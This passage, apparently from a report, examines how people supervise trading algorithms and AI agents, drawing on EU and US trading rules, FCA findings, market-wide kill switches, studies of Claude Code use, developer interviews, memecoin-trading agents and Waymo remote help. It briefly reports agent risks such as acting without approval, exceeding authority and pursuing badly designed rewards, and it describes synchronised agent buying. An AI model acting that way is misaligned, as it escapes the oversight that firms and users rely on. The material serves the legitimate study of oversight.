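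A person who knows something the algorithm doesn't can improve on it even if she forecasts less accurately. For example, if the pension fund's manager calls to say the fund is cutting its order, the supervisor should stop the client buyer from completing the original amount, however accurate its price forecasts are.

A recent loss is rarely information of this kind. It is already in the strategy's record, and a single losing day barely changes the probability that the strategy has failed. A loss can still be useful if it prompts the supervisor to investigate and she finds, say, that an exchange has raised its fees. If she isn't sure whether she is reacting to such a fact or to the loss, she could ask herself whether she would still override the strategy if she had learned the fact on a profitable day.

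These experiments support scepticism about overrides made without outside information, but they don't show how much an informed override is worth. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had the same data as the model, plus whatever they happened to know about American states. The traders in the robot experiment all knew how to work out the share's value, and their advantage over a robot was that they could change their minds. Logg's security professionals may have had relevant knowledge of their own, but nobody measured it.

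The experiments also used statistical formulas and fixed-price robots, which can't take in a new fact that the supervisor learns from a telephone call. A language-model agent sometimes can, so the supervisor could tell it what she knows and override it only if it ignored or misinterpreted the information.

### Why a firm's own records can mislead

A trading firm could try to measure the value of overrides from its own history, but the supervisor chooses when to override, and she does so at unusual moments. Take the sound strategy from the pause calculations, which earns an average of $1 million a year with a volatility of $1 million, or about $83,000 a month with a volatility of $289,000. Suppose she pauses it for a month after any month in which it loses more than $300,000, which happens about one month in eleven. The average loss in those months is about $435,000. The strategy loses nothing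 while paused, so in a before-and-after comparison she appears to save $435,000 a month. If she had left it running, it would have earned $83,000 on average.

Comparisons between firms have a similar weakness. In their follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms in which firms that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. The algorithms may be the reason, but firms that adopt them may also have better data and more careful staff, so the survey can't show how much a firm would gain by overriding its models less.

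Hindsight also distorts the record, because people remember the overrides that worked. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 overrides, each equally likely to save or lose $50,000, and half of them succeed, so the net gain is zero. If the firm's history includes all 50 successes but only 25 of the failures, two-thirds of the recorded overrides helped, and the average gain across all recorded overrides is almost $17,000. Sorting old overrides into "informed" and "emotional" after seeing the results can produce the same illusion, because it is easy to misremember a lucky guess as knowledge.

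Other errors make overrides look worse than they were. To estimate what a paused strategy would have earned, a firm usually has to simulate its trades, and simulations tend to overstate profits. A larger problem is that the overrides that help may be rare but very valuable. Suppose one override in 50 prevents a loss of $5 million and each of the others costs $50,000. Overriding is then worth $51,000 on average, although it helps only 2% of the time. A firm that reviews 20 overrides has a two-in-three chance of finding no successes, and would then conclude that the supervisor should stop interfering. The share of overrides that helped is therefore a poor measure unless the firm also knows how much they helped.

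A firm could avoid most of these distortions by having the supervisor write down her reason, and any fact the strategy lacks, before she acts. When she has no such fact and suspects no malfunction, the firm could grant her request to pause in a randomly chosen half of cases and leave the strategy running in the rest, so that the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance. But with a strategy this volatile, the firm would need about 48 months of results from the cases left running before the standard error fell to half of the $83,000 a month that a pause gives up. At one request a month, that would take eight years.

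## What trading rules require of human supervisors

The law partly determines how closely people at a trading firm must watch its software. In the European Union, the firm's main duties come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. It applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading and doesn't mention AI, so all eight strategies at the hypothetical firm would fall under it, whether they follow fixed rules or learn from data. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU. The British government's published text includes known changes up to June 2026 but omits any that the financial regulators have made with their own powers, so a British firm has to check those separately.

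### Two watchers for every algorithm

While a firm is sending orders to trading venues, two parties must monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm. The other is the risk management function, or an independent control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge her decisions. The firm can outsource the second role. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the people on duty at all times.

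A second watcher helps only if the two watchers tend to miss different faults. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both, but if they rely on the same screen and alerts, nearly 20% may. The news trader's airline purchase broke no limit, so a risk manager who watched only limits and losses would have missed it.

The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The people who receive the alert have no fixed deadline but must respond "in a timely manner". Under the regulation's preamble, they should act as soon as possible, allowing for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". In the earlier queueing example, the supervisor of eight strategies could receive every alert within five seconds and still take 24 minutes on average to get to each one. A regulator would have to judge whether a response after that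 delay was timely.

RTS 6 also doesn't limit how many algorithms one person may watch. A firm needs "a sufficient number of staff" who understand its algorithms, its strategies, the monitoring and the law. It must specify the skills they need, keep those skills up to date through training, and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders. These duties would rule out a supervisor who can read the screen but doesn't know what the options seller is for. They don't include regular hands-on trading, which, going by Bainbridge's argument, a supervisor would need in order to take over from a failed algorithm.

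Once a year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests the software more than the people supervising it. If doubled activity also doubled the calls from the eight strategies, the supervisor would have 96 minutes of work every hour, and her backlog would grow even if the software passed the test.

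### Changing, stopping and restarting an algorithm

Under RTS 6, a supervisor cannot always adjust a strategy on her own authority. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update, and must review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand. The firm decides what counts as material. A narrow definition lets the supervisor make a trend-following strategy respond to an hour of prices instead of twenty minutes without anyone checking her reasoning, while a broad one may force her to wait for approval before making an urgent correction.

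For each material software change, the firm must record when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was, but does not have to record why it was made. A firm that kept only this record could later reconstruct what its supervisors did, but not tell whether they had information the algorithm lacked.

The kill function must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says a single decision should be enough to withdraw them all, and that firms should have procedures for withdrawing orders gradually where an abrupt withdrawal could disrupt the market. To withdraw only the faulty orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader sent each one. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

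Cancelling orders leaves the firm's positions in place, and the regulation separately requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions when an algorithm is down. The firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and it must review and test these arrangements every year. The options seller's plan would have to name someone who can adjust the hedge by hand.

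A trading system must automatically disable itself after a set number of repeated executions of the same strategy, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This can stop malfunctions such as duplicate orders, but not a strategy that trades at a normal rate on a false assumption.

If a hard limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one specific trade. The supervisor therefore has much more freedom to stop a strategy than to let it exceed its limits, which makes sense when a needless stop usually costs less than an uncontrolled order.

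### The American rules

In the United States, the main duty falls on the broker through whom orders reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers were letting customers trade electronically under the broker's own identifier, and the SEC wrote in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that some brokers might not be controlling the resulting risks.

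A broker must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Nasdaq's copy of the rule, *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, also requires that only people and accounts the broker has authorised can use its trading systems, and that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so if the hypothetical firm traded through an American broker, neither its agents nor its supervisor could raise the broker's limits.

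Brokers sometimes raise a customer's credit limit for a particular occasion, and a temporary increase that nobody reverses becomes the new limit. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from the brokers' oversight body, includes questions about whether firms use automated controls to restore the old limit in time, how they train traders to request a change, and how they use tests of their controls to support the chief executive's annual certification. The rule it covers was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, so having the rule was not enough to prevent a disaster.

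FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a system for supervising its staff, with written procedures and named supervisors. In 2017, FINRA also began requiring people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. Registration involves an exam, which makes it harder for programmers to say they didn't know the trading rules, but passing it is weak evidence that someone would notice a faulty strategy.

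These rules are awkward to apply to AI agents because they assign duties to people based on the work they do. If a coding agent rewrites a trend-following algorithm and an employee glances at the result, the firm has to decide who was primarily responsible for the change. The rules may also change, since FINRA (2025) has begun a broad review to modernise its requirements and remove unnecessary burdens.

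### What British inspectors found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, has published one of the few accounts of how firms carry out such duties. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and ranged from small to large. The FCA read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, the accompanying validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to follow up particular points.

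Firms must complete the self-assessment every year. The firm reviews its algorithms and controls, its risk function writes a validation report, internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The FCA found that these documents had improved since an earlier review in 2018, but some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and the training of compliance staff, and some were slow to correct the problems they had identified.

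All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many had placed them on internal servers so that orders that breached the controls could not leave the firm. They introduced algorithms slowly, first sending small pilot trades and scrutinising the results. Many also treated an established algorithm as new when they moved it to another market, a sensible precaution against using software in conditions it wasn't built for.

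Many firms kept detailed inventories that described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner and the people allowed to operate it. Such a description could help a supervisor more than another profit figure, because she can compare it with what the algorithm is doing. If the news trader were described as trading only on new information, the age of a headline would be an obvious check.

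Most of the weaknesses involved people. In some firms, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some compliance staff understood neither the controls nor the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Some inventories did not list who could operate each algorithm. Some firms had no documented definition of a material change, and some that bought algorithms from outside had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed them. The FCA also found that a few employees sometimes had to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts, an instance of the fan-out problem that put them under considerable pressure.

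The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where it thought appropriate, asked for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has met or will meet the requirements. Two firms gave attestations, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. As of September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review.

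Ten firms cannot represent the whole industry, and the FCA gave few counts, so "some firms" could mean two or six. The published findings also have no section on real-time monitoring or the kill function, the two duties closest to the supervisor's daily work. Inspectors judged documents, controls and explanations, but did not report introducing a fault into a firm's systems to see whether anyone noticed.

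For most duties, the proof that a firm has complied differs from the proof that its supervision works:

| Duty | What a firm can show an inspector | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Competent staff | Training records and skill evaluations | The share of planted faults that supervisors find |
| Real-time monitoring | A staff rota and timestamps on alerts | Time from fault to response, including faults with no alert |
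| Kill function | A written policy and a list of people with access | Timed drills that include managing the remaining positions |
| Annual self-assessment | A report that auditors have checked and managers have approved | How many later failures the report had identified as risks |

Some firms may privately collect the evidence in the last column, and a few legal duties come close to requiring it, such as the periodic test of whether staff can reach each other in an emergency. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether firms with better paperwork have supervisors who catch more errors. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they do, since neither training nor working in a team prevented the bias.

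### Fitting AI agents into the rules

Regulators have so far mostly applied the existing trading rules to AI. In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for the national authorities that enforce the European rules, covering areas where their practices had diverged. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in its summary, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, that firms should consider how AI influences their algorithms in the annual self-assessment, even though RTS 6 never mentions AI.

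Human approval does not exempt a firm from the rules. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any parameter of an order, such as its price, for purposes other than routing it. If the news trader proposed each purchase and the supervisor approved it, the firm would still need the limits, the monitoring and the kill function. This is sound, because people who approve many proposals may stop examining them.

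In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report includes a new topic on generative AI. Writing about agents for FINRA, Ruppert lists risks that include acting without human approval, exceeding the user's intended authority and pursuing a badly designed reward. He also warns that people may struggle to trace an agent's reasoning through many steps. The agents he says firms are beginning to explore include some that devise and execute trading strategies. Neither publication creates new requirements. FINRA regards its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm that uses such an agent must work out for itself how to supervise it.

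In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which since 2011 had set out how American banks should test and monitor their models. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, and the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. The guidance would usually cover a bank's statistical model for forecasting bond prices, but not the language model that scores headlines for the news trader.

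Existing rules and practices narrow the gap. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of agentic AI. The market access rule also still applies to brokers' orders, whatever software produced them. However, banks lack a common method for testing an agent before it trades.

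Elsewhere, regulators have drafted guidance specifically for AI. The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover AI agents. The guidelines would have financial firms keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.

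The EU's AI Act adds little for trading. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to interrupt them. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, after a postponement that became law in July 2026. In finance, the list covers judging people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. The list does not include trading, so Article 14 would not cover the eight strategies.

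### Whether existing controls are enough

FMSB, the industry body, argues that existing controls manage many of the risks. It says the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, whatever technique the software uses. A price forecast that feeds an ordinary execution algorithm adds little risk, even if an advanced model produces it. For more ambitious uses, FMSB relies on the hard limits outside the AI and on checks of each model's results.

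The FCA's review supports part of this argument, since all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. But those controls limit the size of an agent's mistake and do not reveal that the agent is making one. FMSB accepts that particular safeguards could fail to keep up with the scale or novelty of a use. It also concedes that market-making agents that learn from their own trades would be hard to fit into the present rules, because it is unclear how a firm should test them or show that its controls are reasonably designed. FMSB's reassurance covers present uses. In its February review, it cited SR 11-7 as one of the frameworks that applied equally to AI, but the replacement for SR 11-7 two months later excluded the kinds of AI that people worry about most.

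British officials seem to disagree about the human role. In *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), speaking as the FCA's director of market oversight, called a human in the loop "essential". He reasoned that a machine will try to maximise profit and may not recognise behaviour an analyst would know is deceptive. In June 2026, Breeden doubted that firms could rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions.

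The two statements are compatible if Holland meant that a person must supervise the system. He did not ask for approval of every order, and RTS 6 does not require it, relying instead on limits, monitoring and the power to stop. Breeden is concerned that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms may need more sophisticated ways to assign responsibility.

Breeden and FMSB differ more over what many agents could do together. Suppose twenty firms run agents that respond to bad news by selling. Each order is within its firm's limits and each supervisor sees a reasonable trade, but together the sales cause a crash. More careful supervision at each firm might not prevent this, because no single firm's trades look wrong. FMSB recognises that synchronised trading could amplify price movements, but judges the present risk limited because people still supervise the systems.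 Supervision is a good safeguard against one agent running out of control, but a weaker one against a crash caused by many agents that each behave as intended.

### A stop for the whole market

Breeden therefore asks whether authorities need to be able to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She mentions circuit breakers and kill switches as comparisons but does not propose a specific design.

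Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move without anyone having to find the cause first. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. But these halts come only after the fall, and they stop sensible trades along with faulty ones.

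A switch that stopped only AI agents would be more selective, but someone would have to decide which systems it covered. FMSB notes that people disagree about whether some machine-learning methods count as AI at all. The client buyer, for example, uses ordinary rules to split its order but might take its price forecasts from an AI model. Including every such system could halt much of the market, while a narrower definition might miss the agents that caused the fall.

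Stopping the right agents could still make the fall worse. Suppose there are orders to buy 1,000 futures contracts within five points of the current price, and AI agents placed the orders for 700 of those contracts. A sale of 600 contracts would then move the price by no more than five points. If the switch removed the agents' orders, only 300 contracts' worth would remain, and the same sale would push the price down by more than five points. RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its own algorithms without causing disorder, but there may still be disorder if every firm shuts down at once.

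Stopping everyone avoids this imbalance but leaves all firms with the positions they hold. The options seller, for example, could not adjust its hedge. If only one exchange stopped, the fund arbitrageur might be able to trade the fund but not the shares inside it, and investors who wanted to sell might turn to another market or country. An effective stop could therefore require several exchanges and regulators to agree within minutes.

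Traders may also rush to sell when they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker under which a 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed the falls on traders rushing to sell before the halt, although share prices were already under pressure and nobody can know how far they would have fallen without the rule. A halt that officials trigger at their discretion would be harder to anticipate, but the officials would have to distinguish a fault from a justified fall in prices while the market was moving.

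Restarting trading would also be difficult, because supervisors at every firm would have to check positions, data and limits at the same time, and the agents might all try to trade as soon as the market reopened. A staged return, beginning with small orders, could reduce that risk if the authorities had planned it beforehand.

The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of how an agent's design affects herding. Breeden suggests this work could also explore market-wide safeguards. Researchers could compare different triggers and restart plans without endangering a real market. The results would depend on how closely the simulated agents resembled real ones, and firms keep the details of their trading agents secret.

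## How people supervise agents in everyday use

Trading firms keep the details of their agents secret, so the largest records of people supervising agents come from software development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, can study how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a *turn*. By default the user must approve every action, but they can turn on automatic approval.

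Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. They could not read customers' transcripts for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

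### From approving to interrupting

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

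That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that people may be changing a default setting they never liked. Heavy users may also have preferred automatic approval from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

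A rate per turn also doesn't account for how much the agent does in each turn. Suppose a beginner's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 12. A beginner who interrupts 5% of turns interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so once per 133. The experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but let more actions pass between interruptions. The action counts come from a later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), where they are typical of people whom Claude rated as novices and experts at their task. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, so it is unknown whether the rate per action fell.

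Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% |

The remaining third had other reasons. The largest group, at 32%, combines cases where the person knew something the agent didn't with cases where the agent made a mistake with information it already had. A supervisor would want to separate these. At most 32% of these interruptions therefore supplied missing technical context, unless some of the unlisted reasons did so too. About one interruption in five had nothing to do with a fault in the agent's work, because the person had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their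 mind.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Asking makes an agent easier to supervise because people don't have to notice every problem themselves, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

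People were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones when they used agents that customers had built themselves. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. About 8,000 of the sampled actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Claude rated one group of agents, which traded cryptocurrency for profit, among the most autonomous, at 7.7 out of 10, but rated its risk at only 2.2. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real.

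The later study, from June, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures who made the decisions, so it cannot show whether automatic approval and interruptions kept rising. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per prompt.

People who knew their task well got better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' still ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. This agrees with the experiment on hidden coding faults. However, Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could have made its user look like an expert.

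Some tools now use software to review an agent's actions before involving its supervisor. In one mode of Cursor's coding tool, a classifier reviews actions that fixed rules don't cover. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and explains why to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Only about 7% of conversations lead to any interruption of the user. This lets the supervisor focus on fewer cases, but a low interruption rate is good only if the classifier rarely lets a harmful action through.

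### What developers do before, during and after a task

Usage records cannot show what people look at before letting an agent continue. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers about this in hour-long interviews in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft, because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

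Developers did much of their supervision before the agent acted. They set standing limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and some maintained a file of instructions about the project. Others kept the default settings. For each task, developers drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. Developers found it hard to know how much to explain. A developer might tell the agent to use Python, which seemed too obvious to mention, but leave out a security requirement that any colleague would have assumed.

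Most participants hardly watched the agent while it worked. They glanced at its log or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway was often unreliable. One developer found that once an agent had gone off course, it did not recover even when given the right information, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants talked most about checking the finished work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Corrections led to more checking, because an agent asked to fix one fault might also change code in several other places, and the developer then had to review everything again.

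To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

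The coding and Magentic-UI experiments give reason to worry about the first two. Skimming catches faults that look odd, such as an unneeded function, but not ones like the missing refund in the coding experiment.

The last shortcut is the riskiest, because a person's check is weakest where the agent is hardest to judge. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed. As with two watchers at a trading firm, comparing two agents helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

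These interviews seem to conflict with Anthropic's account of experienced users who actively monitor their agents. The interviews came before the period that Anthropic studied, which may explain part of the difference. The developers also gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and the median turn in Claude Code also lasted only about 45 seconds. But a person can interrupt an agent without having monitored it much. Seventeen per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can often notice a stuck agent without following its work.

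A sample of seventeen people is too small to show how common these habits are. The participants described their own behaviour. The interviewers asked specifically about the time before, during and after a task, and those questions shaped the categories. The participants were also early adopters at well-resourced companies, so developers with less experience or tighter budgets may supervise agents quite differently.

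### Trading accounts that owners could steer

Most of these developers could undo a bad edit before it reached anyone else. Account owners in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day experiment that began in February 2026, had real money at stake. They funded 3,505 accounts, called vaults, with the cryptocurrency ether, and a language-model agent traded each one. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents traded about $20 million. They could choose from 12 assets, all *memecoins*, which are tokens that people buy mainly because others are talking about them. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a price had to rise by nearly 5% for an agent to break even after buying and selling.

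Barton and colleagues work for DXRG, the company that ran the experiment, and almost all the evidence about it comes from them. Outsiders can inspect the trades on a public blockchain, so claims about who bought what are easier to check than claims about why they bought it.

Owners set the agent's mandate with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification. They could add written strategies with a priority and an expiry date. They could also cap the size of each trade, and software outside the model enforced the cap. An unhappy owner could change these settings, withdraw uninvested ether, or close the account and sell its holdings. They could also pause the agent, but the vault would still hold its tokens.

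The agent decided what to trade and when. Twelve to fifteen times an hour, it received the latest prices, its holdings and the owner's instructions, and had to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could not place trades themselves, but they could ask for a particular trade in writing, because agents were instructed to carry out high-priority strategies such as "buy now" or "sell 50%" whenever possible.

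The sliders changed how the agents traded. Agents traded on 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest, while the trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. An owner who retuned an agent could expect it to trade roughly as intended, though not necessarily at a profit. Before the launch, DXRG also tested how the wording of instructions affected the agents.

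Barton and colleagues do not report how often owners paused an agent, changed its settings or closed an account. Their closest evidence comes from 87 owners who never used the chat but actively adjusted the sliders and strategies. Of these, 41% (about 36 people) ended with a profit, the highest share in any active group. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 51%, and picking the best of several groups also tends to exaggerate its advantage. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. But the owners who gave concrete instructions may also have known more about trading, and as Barton and colleagues stress, the instructions were not randomly assigned.

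On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but they all saw the same market, and each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum that the next agents saw. The whole experiment produced about 300,000 recorded actions on the blockchain, or roughly 600 an hour across all tokens, so the FEET purchases in that hour alone were more than twice the hourly average for all actions.

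Every agent used the same language model and a prompt built from the same template. Barton and colleagues think this probably amplified the rush, but they do not claim to have isolated a cause. Human traders also chase rising assets. Running the same market with several models would have helped separate the explanations.

Two other figures are weaker evidence about the agents' collective behaviour than they appear. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. If most of the recorded actions were trades, the average token had about eight trades every ten minutes, so a moderately busy period could count as a cascade. The researchers also report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token, which they take as a sign that the agents did not all behave alike. But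 a period with 400 purchases and one sale would be included in that figure.

The FEET purchases are harder to dismiss because, as in the earlier example of twenty firms selling at once, each owner would have seen only one reasonable trade. For this reason, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, DXRG's response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, recommends monitoring whole populations of agents. It also accepts that one small market does not establish an effect on the financial system.

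### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has a better-defined arrangement between people and machines. About 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, but this ratio is not a measured fan-out, because some cars are parked or charging and some staff do specialised work.

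The number of rides gives a better idea of the workload. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours in that time, so there are at least 34 rides for each hour worked. Even if the staff did nothing but help with rides, they could spend an average of no more than about 1 minute 46 seconds on each. Most rides must therefore need little or no help.

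Staff can supervise so many cars because they don't drive them. Futurism quotes Waymo's head of operations as saying that staff answer requests from the car and give advice that the driving system can use or reject. They might suggest a path around an obstacle, for example. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) adds that the car may still stop if the driving system determines that stopping is safest, and that a roadside team may then have to collect it. In a letter to Congress in February 2026, the company said it had never used remote driving. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. A separate American team deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

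Unlike the options seller, a car can usually stop safely while it waits for help, although it may block traffic or an ambulance. Trading firms should therefore be cautious about adopting Waymo's ratio.

The arrangement also depends on the car requesting help when it needs it, and a car that confidently misreads a situation may never do so. The car may have to guard against mistakes by remote staff as well. All seven companies that answered an inquiry by US Senator Ed Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from these staff, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

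A senator asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene in their autonomous vehicles, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo publishes the delay on its connection, typically 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, but this doesn't show how long a car will wait for someone to answer. People outside the company would need the number of calls, their length and the waiting time to work out whether 70 people are enough on a bad day.

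### Skilled monitoring or people out of the loop

In coding, where the records are most detailed, people disagree about what rising autonomy means. Anthropic thinks experienced users are supervising in a better way. It argues that approving every action creates work without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people instead need to be able to see what the agent is doing and step in when necessary. Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action.

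Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who face constant requests for approval stop reading them, and that agents produce more plans, explanations and results than anyone can follow. Like Bainbridge, they expect supervisors to lose their skills without practice. If companies also train agents on these supervisors' responses, careless approval could make later agents worse.

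Although their conclusions differ, neither side believes that a person clicking "approve" guarantees safety. They disagree over whether someone who has stopped approving each step still understands the work well enough to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses for thought and displays that help people catch up with what an agent has done, and they want employers to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. Anthropic also calls for better visibility and simple ways to intervene, but it trusts users more to find a good method themselves.

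Neither side has decisive evidence from a neutral source. Anthropic sells the agent whose users it describes. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and present no new measurements of people who supervise agents. They cite the developer interviews for several claims, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent confirmation.

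The number of interventions alone is also a poor measure of the quality of supervision, since a rise and a fall may each be a good sign. Anthropic treats more interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and Anthropic treats that fall as good news too. Both interpretations may be correct.

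Suppose an experienced user supervises 1,000 turns, of which 100 contain a serious mistake, and interrupts 90. If 80 of the interruptions fall on turns with a mistake, the user has caught 80% of the mistakes and is supervising well. If only 20 do, the user has missed 80 mistakes and interrupted 70 turns unnecessarily. The interruption rate in the usage record is 9% in both cases.

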